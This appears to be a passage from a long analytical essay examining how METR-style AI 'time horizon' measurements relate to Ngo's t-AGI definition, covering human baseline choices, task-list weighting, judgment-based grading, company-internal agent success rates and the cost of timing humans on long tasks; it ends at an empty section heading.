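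METR's reasons for not relying on a 99% horizon are partly practical. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. Faulty tasks would also matter much more. If the scoring program wrongly rejected correct answers on 2 tasks in 100, even a perfect system would score 98% and have no 99% horizon, whereas its 50% horizon would hardly change. Extrapolating the curve for Opus 4.5 on the original suite gives a 95% horizon of just under two minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but these values depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

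METR also argues that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so horizons at higher reliability should follow a similar trend. If so, requiring higher reliability delays each milestone by a fixed period. Because 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons and the doubling time is seven months, the delay is 14 to 18 months. A delay of that length would matter a lot to an employer but would only modestly change a forecast that spans decades.

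The individual models fit this less neatly. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon on the original suite doubled, while the 80% horizon only went from 25 minutes to 27. The 80% horizon then rose steeply, to about four hours for Mythos Preview according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, although that figure comes from the later suite. Reliability may have caught up in 2026, or the 27-minute figure may have been due to chance results on a few short tasks. Four hours is well within the range of METR's tasks, so Marcus was right that the suite could still separate the best models at 80%.

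The 50% bar is less arbitrary as a stand-in for t than Marcus suggests. Ngo asks for success on "most" tasks, so a system that loses on 49% of them can still be a t-AGI. The people in METR's study also failed often. On many of the longer tasks, fewer than half of their attempts succeeded, and the same method gave them a horizon of about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours of work per task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on. Even so, an expert's chance of completing a hard day-long task is well below the 99% that critics sometimes demand of AI systems.

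How much a failure matters depends on the work. A commenter under Marcus's essay observed that a programmer who reviews everything before using it can discard the failures, but a company that sends results straight to customers cannot. Success half the time is valuable to the programmer only if checking the work takes much less effort than doing it, as it often does in software.

Recent figures from inside AI companies support Marcus more than METR's own data do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Logistic curves through the midpoints of these ranges give a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from about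 13 minutes to 16. These are rough estimates from two points per month, and the 80% values lie far outside the ranges used. But Naam, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, and Google's at nine.

Those horizons are far shorter than the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's suite. Part of the difference arises because the organisations count different people's hours. METR's baseliners don't know the project beforehand, and when Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own programming issues, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a 40-hour task on METR's scale might take roughly two to eight hours on OpenAI's, which could account for most of the gap at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds that extrapolations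 from METR's data are 33 and 41 times the companies' figures, too large a difference for familiarity with the project to explain alone.

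## Which humans set the standard

METR's task lengths are based on how long particular people took under particular conditions. If those people had taken twice as long on every task, every model's time horizon would double, even though the models would be no more capable.

Ngo's definition does not specify most of these conditions, including which tools the experts may use, what their pay rewards and how to treat failed attempts.

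### The people METR timed

METR looked for people who knew the field but had never seen the task. Kwa and colleagues report that most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST, they worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and could not use certain AI tools. METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating.

Other parts of the suite had different rules. METR's own employees set the times for tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, using special timing software because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to every attempt. METR let people use AI tools on RE-Bench. If nobody had succeeded at an HCAST task, METR used the task creator's forecast of the time needed, according to *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses the public part of HCAST. A task's creator already knows where the difficulty lies, so they can easily misjudge how long a newcomer would need.

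Even carefully measured completion times reflect more than a task's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues annotated recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to forward a network port.

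### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues also tested how much familiarity with a project matters, using issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The maintainers, who look after the code and approve changes to it, had fixed the issues as part of their normal work. Outside contractors attempted four of them. Maintainers graded the results as they would any proposed change, giving 1 to a fix they could accept as is and 0 to one that needed fundamental rework.

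| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Difference | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plotting step that fails with a "file not found" error | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 1 |
| A missing correction in the bootstrap | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 0.25 |
| One half of a two-part request (slightly altered) | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 1 |
| Simple comments in ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 0.75 |

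These issues account for Kwa and colleagues' finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the same factor applies to Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon, the model can replace only 18 to 64 minutes of work by someone who knows the code. At a doubling time of seven months, that gap amounts to between 16 and 29 months of progress.

But the factor may not apply to long tasks. The contractors needed 64 to 93 minutes more than the maintainers on every issue, including the one that took the maintainer four times as long as the others. This looks more like a fixed set-up time of about 80 minutes than a multiplier. If so, a task that takes a maintainer four hours would take a contractor about 320 minutes, and the two groups would hardly differ on a week-long job. Familiarity would then explain almost none of the gap between METR's long horizons and the shorter ones that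 OpenAI's figures imply. Four issues are too few to settle this, and a large project probably takes more than 80 minutes to learn. METR also designed its main tasks to need little background knowledge, so familiarity should matter less on them in either case.

The AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Adding comments to ten files took a maintainer five minutes, yet the three models tested, all from 2024, never fully succeeded in about 30 runs. Kwa and colleagues suggest that time horizons correspond better to the labour of a person with little context than to an insider's. But contractors often struggled because they did not know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider code base. The match could therefore weaken as models improve.

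A fixed set-up time for contractors would also change the growth rate, because it lengthens short tasks proportionally more than long ones. Suppose set-up adds 80 minutes and a model's horizon in contractor time doubles from 90 minutes to 180. In maintainer time, the horizon rises tenfold, from 10 minutes to 100.

Something similar may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes in open-source software. Its task lengths are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. With these estimates, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's suite. Kwa and colleagues found that the estimates for the easiest tasks were shorter than the times contractors took. This would understate the weaker models' horizons and overstate the rate of later growth.

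### Attempts that fail

Because METR averages only the successful attempts, hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose six engineers would need 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 12 hours to finish a task, but anyone who hasn't finished after five hours gives up. Three succeed, and the geometric mean of their times is 2.9 hours. Including the times the three slower engineers would have needed raises it to 5 hours.

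Failed attempts would count under Ngo's definition, because an expert who hasn't finished when time runs out loses to a system that has. In the example, half of the engineers finish within four hours, so the catch-up time is four hours rather than 2.9. On the longer METR tasks where most attempts failed, the recorded times show only that most experts would need longer than they were willing or able to spend.

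Kwa and colleagues left out failed human attempts for two reasons. Estimating how people's success rises with time would have taken far more attempts per task, and many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, an interruption or too little expertise in the field. Treating every failed five-hour attempt as proof that the person needed more than five hours would overestimate the task's length if some people had simply lost interest. Kwa and colleagues still accept that their method underestimates how long the long tasks take people, and therefore understates what AI can do.

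*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post of 29 November, estimated the size of this effect. It replaces METR's single length for each task with a range that reflects failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and unmeasured lengths. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, equivalent to two and a half to four months of progress at the original doubling time. METR expected a change in this direction, but the exact figures need an independent check because AI wrote nearly all of the analysis code and the post had no comments when it appeared.

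The standard can also account for human failures. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares each model's success rate with that of METR's baseliners at the same task length, instead of with a fixed 50%. The horizon is then the longest task length at which the model is more reliable than the baseliners, which is closer to Ngo's idea of beating experts. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

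The result depends heavily on how hard people tried. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* measures the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as the task length at which its success rate crosses that of people, which gives the figure in the title, about 845,000 years. If people with better incentives would have done about twice as well, the horizon drops to about 36 minutes. Success falls slowly with task length for both people and AI, so a small shift in one curve can greatly change where they cross. The projected date at which AI matches people moves only from early 2026 to late 2026.

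### Few baseliners from one network

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human times come from too few people and from too narrow a group. METR recruited 140 engineers for HCAST, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and each attempted about four tasks. The 97 HCAST tasks in the original suite have 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. Witkin calls it "unscientific in the extreme" to generalise from three acquaintances of METR staff to all software engineers.

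Three people are too few to establish whether a system beats most experts at a single task. A system that beats 60% of all experts would beat at least two of three randomly chosen experts only 65% of the time. But these random errors largely cancel out over a hundred tasks, since some tasks happen to get slow baseliners and others fast ones. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by only 14%.

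Recruiting through a network is a more serious problem, because adding people from the same network would not correct the bias. If the error were as large as the typical spread between people and ran in the same direction on every task, it would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The table applies the various estimates to Opus 4.5 using simple arithmetic, so its horizons are not new measurements.

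| Change to the human times | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| None (METR, January 2026) | 320 minutes |
| Arithmetic instead of geometric means | about 400 minutes |
| Failed attempts taken into account | about 410 to 470 minutes |
| Everyone slower by the spread between people | about 740 minutes |
| Everyone faster by the spread between people | about 140 minutes |

METR's own interval, 170 to 729 minutes, covers nearly the same range as the last two rows but doesn't account for this kind of error. The bias probably works against Witkin's case. Kwa and colleagues think METR's baseliners were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. If so, average engineers would need longer for the same tasks, and horizons measured against them would be longer too.

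Witkin also objects to paying baseliners by the hour, since they earned more by working slowly. They received $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Those who succeeded received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people had spent on the task, and the fastest of them also received the full rate multiplied by that average. At $100 an hour and an average of four hours, someone who succeeds fastest, in three hours, earns $900, while someone who succeeds in six hours earns $800. The bonuses therefore reward speed for people who expect to be fastest, but anyone without a chance of that earns another $100 for each extra hour.

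Slow work lengthens the recorded times, but the scheme's incentive to give up early shortens them by removing the slowest people from the average. The net effect could lengthen or shorten the horizons.

In January 2026, METR published a note on the limits of its method that covers some of the same ground without mentioning Witkin. The note's author, a main author on the original study, concedes that the tasks with baselines have few of them and that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. But he argues that because task lengths vary by a factor of about 10,000, even an error that grows with task length should change the doubling time only slightly. He does not discuss recruitment through employees' networks.

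ErnestScribbler's results support this defence, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out that stronger baseliners had attempted the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data to check. If baseliners were typical on one-minute tasks but twice as fast as typical on eight-hour tasks, with the difference growing steadily in between, the range from one minute to eight hours would cover about ten doublings instead of nine. METR's original doubling time would then fall from 207 days to about 186, a modest change for a large difference in skill.

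Over shorter periods, a similar error could matter more. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025. METR revised the estimated human times of 26 tasks when it enlarged the suite in January 2026 (METR, 2026).

Other benchmarks show similar growth, but they only partly settle the matter. In a comment on Transformer, the site that published his article, Witkin replied that many of the human times in these benchmarks are also guesses by the people who annotated the tasks. Guesses can share a bias, but to create a false exponential trend, the bias would have to grow with task length in a similar way in each benchmark.

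### What to report about a baseline

Readers can judge such biases only if testers describe the people they timed. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, testers should report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, their results and the resources they could use. Testers should also report any differences between the human test and the AI's. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and provide another point of comparison, such as expert judgments with a description of how these were obtained.

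Most of METR's original suite does well on these criteria, since Kwa and colleagues describe the recruits' backgrounds, the test environment and the rules on AI tools. The 26 longest tasks that METR had not timed by January are harder to assess because their lengths are based on judgment. Answering ErnestScribbler's question requires records of who attempted which tasks or, better still, random assignment of people to tasks; a list of qualifications would not be enough.

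### Experts who use AI

METR's human standard varies between benchmarks in whether people could use AI. Its HCAST times exclude attempts that used forbidden AI tools, while its RE-Bench pass marks come from people who were allowed to use AI. Kwa and colleagues note that this may have raised the human scores. The difference was probably modest with the tools available in 2024.

An expert at a company like OpenAI who works without AI is no longer working normally. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, up 62% from September. That would pay for 16 hours of human work at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for expert labour in its speedrun study. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount.

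Ngo's scale becomes almost useless if the expert can use the system under test. An expert with enough time can run the system and submit its result unchanged, which guarantees at least a tie. The system could therefore beat sensible experts only when they had too little time to run it. A system that took 20 minutes to finish its work could hardly rank above a 20-minute AGI, however good the work was, and a faster version that produced identical work would rank lower.

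Allowing only older AI tools avoids this problem, but the standard still moves whenever the permitted tools change. If last year's agents halve the time experts need for every task, an eight-hour task becomes a four-hour task and every model's horizon halves. A series that combined aided and unaided times would show slower progress than one that kept to a single rule. Testers can keep the standard constant by specifying either experts without AI or experts with the tools of a stated year.

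The standard of skill can change even if the rule for choosing the humans stays the same. As engineers lose practice at working without AI, they may take longer to complete tasks without it, and an unchanged model could then appear to improve. It may also get harder to recruit people to work without AI once they have stopped doing so.

Even measuring how long an expert takes is becoming difficult. METR reported in February 2026 that many developers now use agents to work on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on time per task. An engineer who supervises four agents for eight hours may finish four tasks without spending a clear amount of time on any of them. An employer choosing between AI systems may care most about what such an engineer can do, but a forecaster comparing models from different years needs times from people working under the same rules. The attempts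 METR recorded for its original study still provide such times for the tasks they cover. New long tasks will need new recordings, which will have to come from engineers who are used to working with agents.

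## Which tasks stand for "most cognitive tasks"

Testers need a list of tasks as well as timed experts to apply Ngo's phrase "most cognitive tasks". No agreed list of cognitive tasks exists, so testers have no agreed total against which to measure "most".

METR ran into this problem when it enlarged its suite in January 2026. It had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks and accepted that the update would slightly change "the quantity being estimated". It added that the work had highlighted the importance of defining the distribution of tasks. METR had earlier described the suite as datasets that capture the skills of research and software engineering, which specifies the fields the tasks come from but not how many of each kind there should be.

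### Where a list of tasks could come from

A tester could draw tasks at random from O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. OpenAI built GDPval in a broadly similar way from 44 occupations. But if every occupation has the same chance of selection, astronomers count as much as nurses, who are far more numerous. An occupational list also leaves out unpaid cognitive tasks, such as planning a family's finances or learning a language.

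Testers can weight tasks by hours worked or by wages so that rare occupations do not count as much as common ones. Weighting by hours makes a clerk's afternoon and a surgeon's afternoon count equally, while weighting by wages makes the surgeon's count more. The tester must also decide whether to count tasks or the time they take. Suppose an office worker spends four hours a day on one report and four hours answering 240 messages, at a minute each. If every task counts once, messages make up 99.6% of the tasks, and a system that handles them well satisfies "most" however bad its reports are. If tasks are weighted by hours, messages make up exactly half, so handling them well is not enough to satisfy "most".

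According to *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, the research firm SemiAnalysis's GDPx benchmark of November 2026 covers 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. SemiAnalysis deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance because it expects AI's first large revenues to come from the sectors with the highest returns. The list is sensible for an investor, but as a sample of cognitive tasks it depends on a business forecast that may be wrong.

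Basing the list on a theory of cognition would make it independent of any particular economy. Hendrycks et al. and Burnell et al. each start from about ten mental faculties or domains, and a tester could set the same number of tasks for each. But it is hard to see why attention should count exactly as much as reasoning. Tests of a single faculty are also mostly short. An expert gains little from having a month for a memory test, so such a list could hardly distinguish a 1-day AGI from a 1-month AGI.

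The easiest source of tasks is a record of what people already ask AI to do. In September 2026, OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents with a classification that Epoch AI had modelled on O*NET. The classification divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning accounted for very little of the text the agents produced, although OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. If tasks were weighted by use, planning would almost disappear from the list because people still do it themselves.

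### How the weights change t

Suppose a tester knows the catch-up time for five kinds of task, meaning the time limit at which half of the experts match or beat the system. The numbers are invented, and the last three columns give three possible sets of weights.

| Kind of task | Catch-up time | Share of hours worked | Share of wages | Share of requests to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a project | 10 minutes | 15% | 30% | 5% |
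| Negotiate a contract | 30 minutes | 15% | 25% | 5% |
| Answer customers' letters | 1 hour | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| Translate a document | 4 hours | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| Write a short program | 10 hours | 10% | 15% | 45% |

On the budget reading, the system's t is the weighted median of the catch-up times. Weighting tasks by hours worked puts the median among the letters, so t is one hour. Weighting by wages puts more than half of the weight on planning and negotiating, so t drops to 30 minutes. Weighting by requests to AI puts 70% of the weight on translation and programming, so t rises to four hours. The longest of these values is eight times the shortest, for the same system and the same experts. If t doubled every seven months, the pace METR first found for software horizons, that difference would equal 21 months of progress.

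The weights also determine which improvements change t. If experts needed 20 hours instead of ten to match the system at programming, t would stay the same under all three sets of weights. If they needed an hour instead of 30 minutes to match it at negotiating, t would double under the wage weights and stay the same under the other two. A median changes only when values near the middle change, so a system can improve greatly at its best tasks without affecting t.

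### How far horizons differ between fields

Real differences between fields are much larger than those in the example. In a cross-domain study from July 2025, METR estimated time horizons on nine benchmarks, in areas including software, mathematics, computer use through the screen, and video. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning.

Growth rates also varied. The median doubling time was about four months, but individual benchmarks ranged from 2.5 to 17 months. A horizon grows 28-fold in a year at the fastest of these rates and 1.6-fold at the slowest. A software trend can therefore approximate the growth of t only if software improves about as fast as the fields near the middle of the list, and the weights determine which fields those are.

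The idea of a time horizon hardly applies to video. Models answered questions about long videos almost as accurately as questions about short ones, perhaps because the answer often lies in a few seconds of footage, however long a person must watch to find it. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly at every video length, its success rate never falls to 50%, so it has no 50% horizon. A tester whose general suite includes video must either leave the video tasks out of the curve or accept a horizon that means little.

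The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has less difficulty choosing which tasks to count for its cyber horizons, because they cover a single field. But even within one field, a result can depend on the developer's safety policy as well as the model's ability. Tamindir reports that safety filters lowered the GDPx scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Across all fields, Opus 5.5 scored highest with 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and Astra with 9.6%. When SemiAnalysis removed the three fields in which the filters intervened (cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment), Astra came first.

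Every model scored zero in law on GDPx, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. The finance tasks require an agent to find what it needs among thousands of files, whereas GDPval's requests come with the relevant material. The scores may also be low partly because fourteen startups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks. Such firms have a commercial reason to prefer tasks that current models fail. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing each model by a profile of its uneven abilities. A profile would at least show a zero in law, which a single value of t hides.

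### Work that a program cannot mark

Fields differ partly in how easily a tester can mark the work. A program can quickly check the result of a verifiable task, such as making software pass its tests. A judgment task has no quick and clear check, so skilled people must assess the result. Most benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks because these are easy to score, which also makes them good training material. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful attempts, which is simple when a program can check for success. Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, credits this method with the gains in coding and mathematics and notes that it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. A suite of only verifiable tasks therefore tests AI on the kind of work it has been best trained to do.

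Kwa and colleagues acknowledged this about METR's suite. In a list of differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes, they say that automatic scoring makes the tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgments. The tasks also involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, they rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes in them rarely have serious consequences. Lee adds that such suites lack the changing goals of office projects and the disagreements colleagues may have afterwards about whether a project went well. He expects these complications to matter more as tasks grow from hours to weeks, and notes that employers also struggle to judge people in these situations.

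METR found that agents' success dropped substantially when people assessed whole pieces of work, compared with automatic scoring. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' fixes that had passed the automatic tests, according to a March 2026 summary in METR's *Notes*.

This could make a time horizon much shorter. Suppose people would also reject half of the passing work on METR's own tasks, at every task length. The fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite implies that it passes 91% of five-minute tasks, so it would produce acceptable work on only about 46% of them. Its 50% horizon would fall from 289 minutes to less than five. This calculation probably overstates the drop, since a five-minute fix gives a maintainer fewer reasons to reject it than a five-hour one.

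People also fail such reviews. METR's maintainers accepted only two of the contractors' four fixes without changes. Agents might also do better if they could revise their work after comments instead of getting a single attempt, and METR warns only that benchmark scores may overstate how useful agents are without more human feedback or better prompting. For Ngo's purposes, though, it is right to judge the whole work, since an expert reader would not rank a fix above a colleague's just because it passed the tests.

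In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added judgment tasks related to AI research to METR's tests. One task asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful. The result shows a clear weakness, but a score of zero doesn't distinguish a model that comes close from one that is hopeless. A tester would need more information to place the models on Ngo's scale, namely how many designs by human researchers the same staff would find useful, and how that number rises when the researchers have a day, a week or a month.

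Another task asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they fell short of human performance. METR (2026) had included a related dataset of rated conceptual arguments in its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Ratings make a judgment task easier to score, because a program can compare the model's rating with the human ones. But this kind of scoring cannot show that a model has better judgment than the people who gave the ratings. At most, it can show that the model agrees with a panel's average more closely than a typical single expert does. Closer agreement would count as beating the expert on Ngo's scale only if the panel's average is a good guide to which arguments are sound.

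Research papers are even harder to grade against an answer key. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a test in which a Princeton-led team worked with the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers, who wrote down their main research questions. Agents then had six days, thousands of dollars of credit and computing power to answer them. The researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. Reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents quickly abandoned these on the basis of poor or synthetic data. Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first day, and both finished with more than half of their credit for using AI models unspent. When criticised, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings.

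The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, a limitation acknowledged in the article. They had also spent months working on the same questions. The test therefore suggests that the agents could not replace a months-long project, but it does not show whether they would have beaten researchers who had only six days.

### OpenAI's records of its own research

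OpenAI can draw on many more tasks because its researchers use agents all day. By October 2026, the agents' estimated success rates without help had reached 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, though the rates differed greatly between kinds of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI with two more from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

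| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Rates also vary across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October.

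Agents did better at communication than at building infrastructure, even though code is easier to check than a report, so these figures do not fit a simple division between verifiable and judgment tasks. Task length may explain some of this, since answering a question probably takes less time than building an environment and the rates by type combine tasks of all lengths. Lenient marking may also contribute, because a weak summary can look complete, whereas faulty code crashes. TechRadar notes that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to fix.

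According to the Russian report, the researchers think their remaining advantage over the agents is judgment, both in choosing promising directions and in assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They credit people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One specialist in pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training, doubted that this advantage would last long. The success rates provide little evidence either way, because researchers delegate so little high-level planning to the agents.

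### Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses company records to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He finds 80% horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, shorter than METR's data suggest. The gap is even larger for "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, which he finds overestimated the length of real tasks AI could do by more than 100 times. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. He attributes the gap to benchmark designers' need for tasks that can be scored automatically, which are tidier than real work.

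Naam projected the long horizons in this comparison rather than measuring them, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score over many benchmarks. Multiplying his company figures by the stated gaps of 33 and 41 gives projected horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's. Using the four hours on METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview instead reduces the gap to 15-fold for OpenAI and 27-fold for Google. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, since models have improved since Mythos Preview, but an error of ten points on the index would change the projection fourfold.

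OpenAI sorted its tasks by estimates of how long a person would need, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. Errors in such estimates can bias the measured horizon. Suppose an agent completes every task that takes less than two hours and none that takes longer. If a quarter of the tasks labelled "30 minutes" really take three hours, the agent succeeds on only 75% of that group. Its 80% horizon then appears to be under half an hour instead of two hours, while its 50% horizon hardly changes. Such errors could partly explain why OpenAI's 80% horizon barely moved during 2026 while its 50% horizon more than doubled.

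The definition of success also differs. In September, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether an agent had succeeded, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If many of those tasks required judgment, excluding them probably makes the agents look better than they are. The November rates make them look worse, because they count only what agents did on their own, whereas over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved at least one human intervention. If that share still held in October, an unaided success rate of 35% would correspond to more than 70% when successes with human help are included. The share has probably fallen, and OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so the true figure may be well below 70%.

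METR's agents also work without help, but they start with complete instructions, whereas a researcher may type two lines and expect to clarify them later. Naam's OpenAI figure already allows for unclear requests, and he says his conclusions hardly depend on the size of the adjustment. Vague requests are a normal part of work, so an agent that needs frequent clarification is less useful to an employer. But this need is a weaker reason to give the agent a low t, because human experts would need the same clarification.

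Naam's claim that the gap is widening depends most on which tasks people delegate. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents, and the company warns that these choices may have changed as the models improved. Suppose that in June 60% of the delegated tasks were monitoring and 40% were code for running finished models, with success rates of 79% and 25%. The overall rate would be 57%. If by October the agents had improved by ten percentage points at both, and researchers had responded by reversing the proportions, the overall rate would still be 57%. Sorting tasks by length would not remove this effect, because two-hour tasks can also become harder. The proportions are invented, but OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work over time. Google's published figures cover only one period, so they cannot show whether the gap is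 growing.

Naam's evidence that there was a large gap in 2026 is much stronger than his evidence that the gap was growing. Differences in familiarity, instructions and the estimation of task lengths could together plausibly explain about a factor of ten, but AI would still be less reliable at this work than METR's curves suggest. OpenAI's figures are also limited, because they cover only the work that one company's researchers chose to delegate. A fairer test would draw tasks at random from everything a team had to do, including work nobody thought of delegating. People would be timed doing some of the same tasks, and judges would compare the results without knowing which came from AI.

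## What it costs to measure long tasks against humans

A tester can afford to time people on randomly drawn tasks when each task takes an hour. Costs rise quickly with task length, because the tester has to pay skilled people for every hour of every attempt, including failed ones.

### The cost of human attempts

Suppose a tester wants k successful attempts at each of N tasks. Each attempt takes t hours, baseliners earn w dollars an hour, and a share s of attempts succeed. The tester needs 1/s attempts per success on average. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, the cost is:

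C = N × k × t × w / s

The figures in the table are based on getting three successes on each of 30 tasks. Assuming half of all attempts succeed, this takes 180 attempts, all paid at an assumed rate of $100 an hour.

| Task length | Hours of expert work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3 | $300 |
| 1 hour | 180 | $18,000 |
| 8 hours | 1,440 | $144,000 |
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 30,060 | $3.0 million |
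| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 360,000 | $36 million |

The table's figures cover a single field, such as software. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, at its minimum rate of $50 an hour. The table puts a month-long task at about $100,000 because it assumes a rate of $100 an hour and six attempts, three of which fail.

The success rate is the least certain assumption. METR's baseliners completed 12-hour tasks only about 20% of the time, and at that rate the month-long tasks would cost $7.5 million. But people who fail often give up early. If failed attempts lasted only half as long as successful ones, the original $3 million estimate would fall to about $2.3 million.

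Higher pay could save money if it motivated more people to finish long tasks. The cost of each successful completion is proportional to pay divided by the success rate, so raising pay from $100 to $150 an hour saves money if it lifts the success rate from 20% to more than 30%.

Ngo's own definition is cheaper to test in one respect, because failed attempts count and the tester doesn't have to divide by the success rate s. Hiring three experts for each of 30 month-long tasks would cost $1.5 million, and the tester would also have to pay judges to compare the results.

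### The shortage of measured long tasks

The human attempts in METR's original study took 2,529 hours, which would cost roughly $130,000 to $250,000 at $50 to $100 an hour, before bonuses. For the HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues obtained 286 usable successes from about 460 attempts (62%). The month-long tasks in the table would need nearly 12 times as many hours as the whole study, and the year-long tasks about 142 times as many.

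METR has added long tasks much faster than it has timed people on them. It reports that only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 have measured times, one fewer than in the original suite. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all 228 tasks, or about 66, use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. About five in six long tasks therefore have estimated lengths, compared with about one in five shorter ones.

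With so few long tasks, a single task or a small choice in the analysis can change the result considerably. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. When METR corrected a regularization mistake in March 2026, it found that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected those of earlier models less.

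Money only partly explains the shortage. If the 26 unmeasured tasks take 16 hours on average, three successes on each would cost about $250,000 by the formula, or $620,000 if only 20% of attempts succeed. The lower figure is about what the hours in the original study would have cost at METR's top rate.

Recruiting people may be harder. Lee doubts that METR could persuade many experienced programmers to spend several weeks on a task, because they would have to leave their jobs. A programmer can fit an eight-hour attempt into a weekend, but a month-long attempt is a temporary job and might need to pay a comparable wage.

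Many programmers also no longer want to work without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up. Baseliners who agree to spend a month without AI may therefore be unusual. A tester could pay more to attract others, but would still have to check that nobody was secretly using AI.

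### Costs beyond the baseliners' pay

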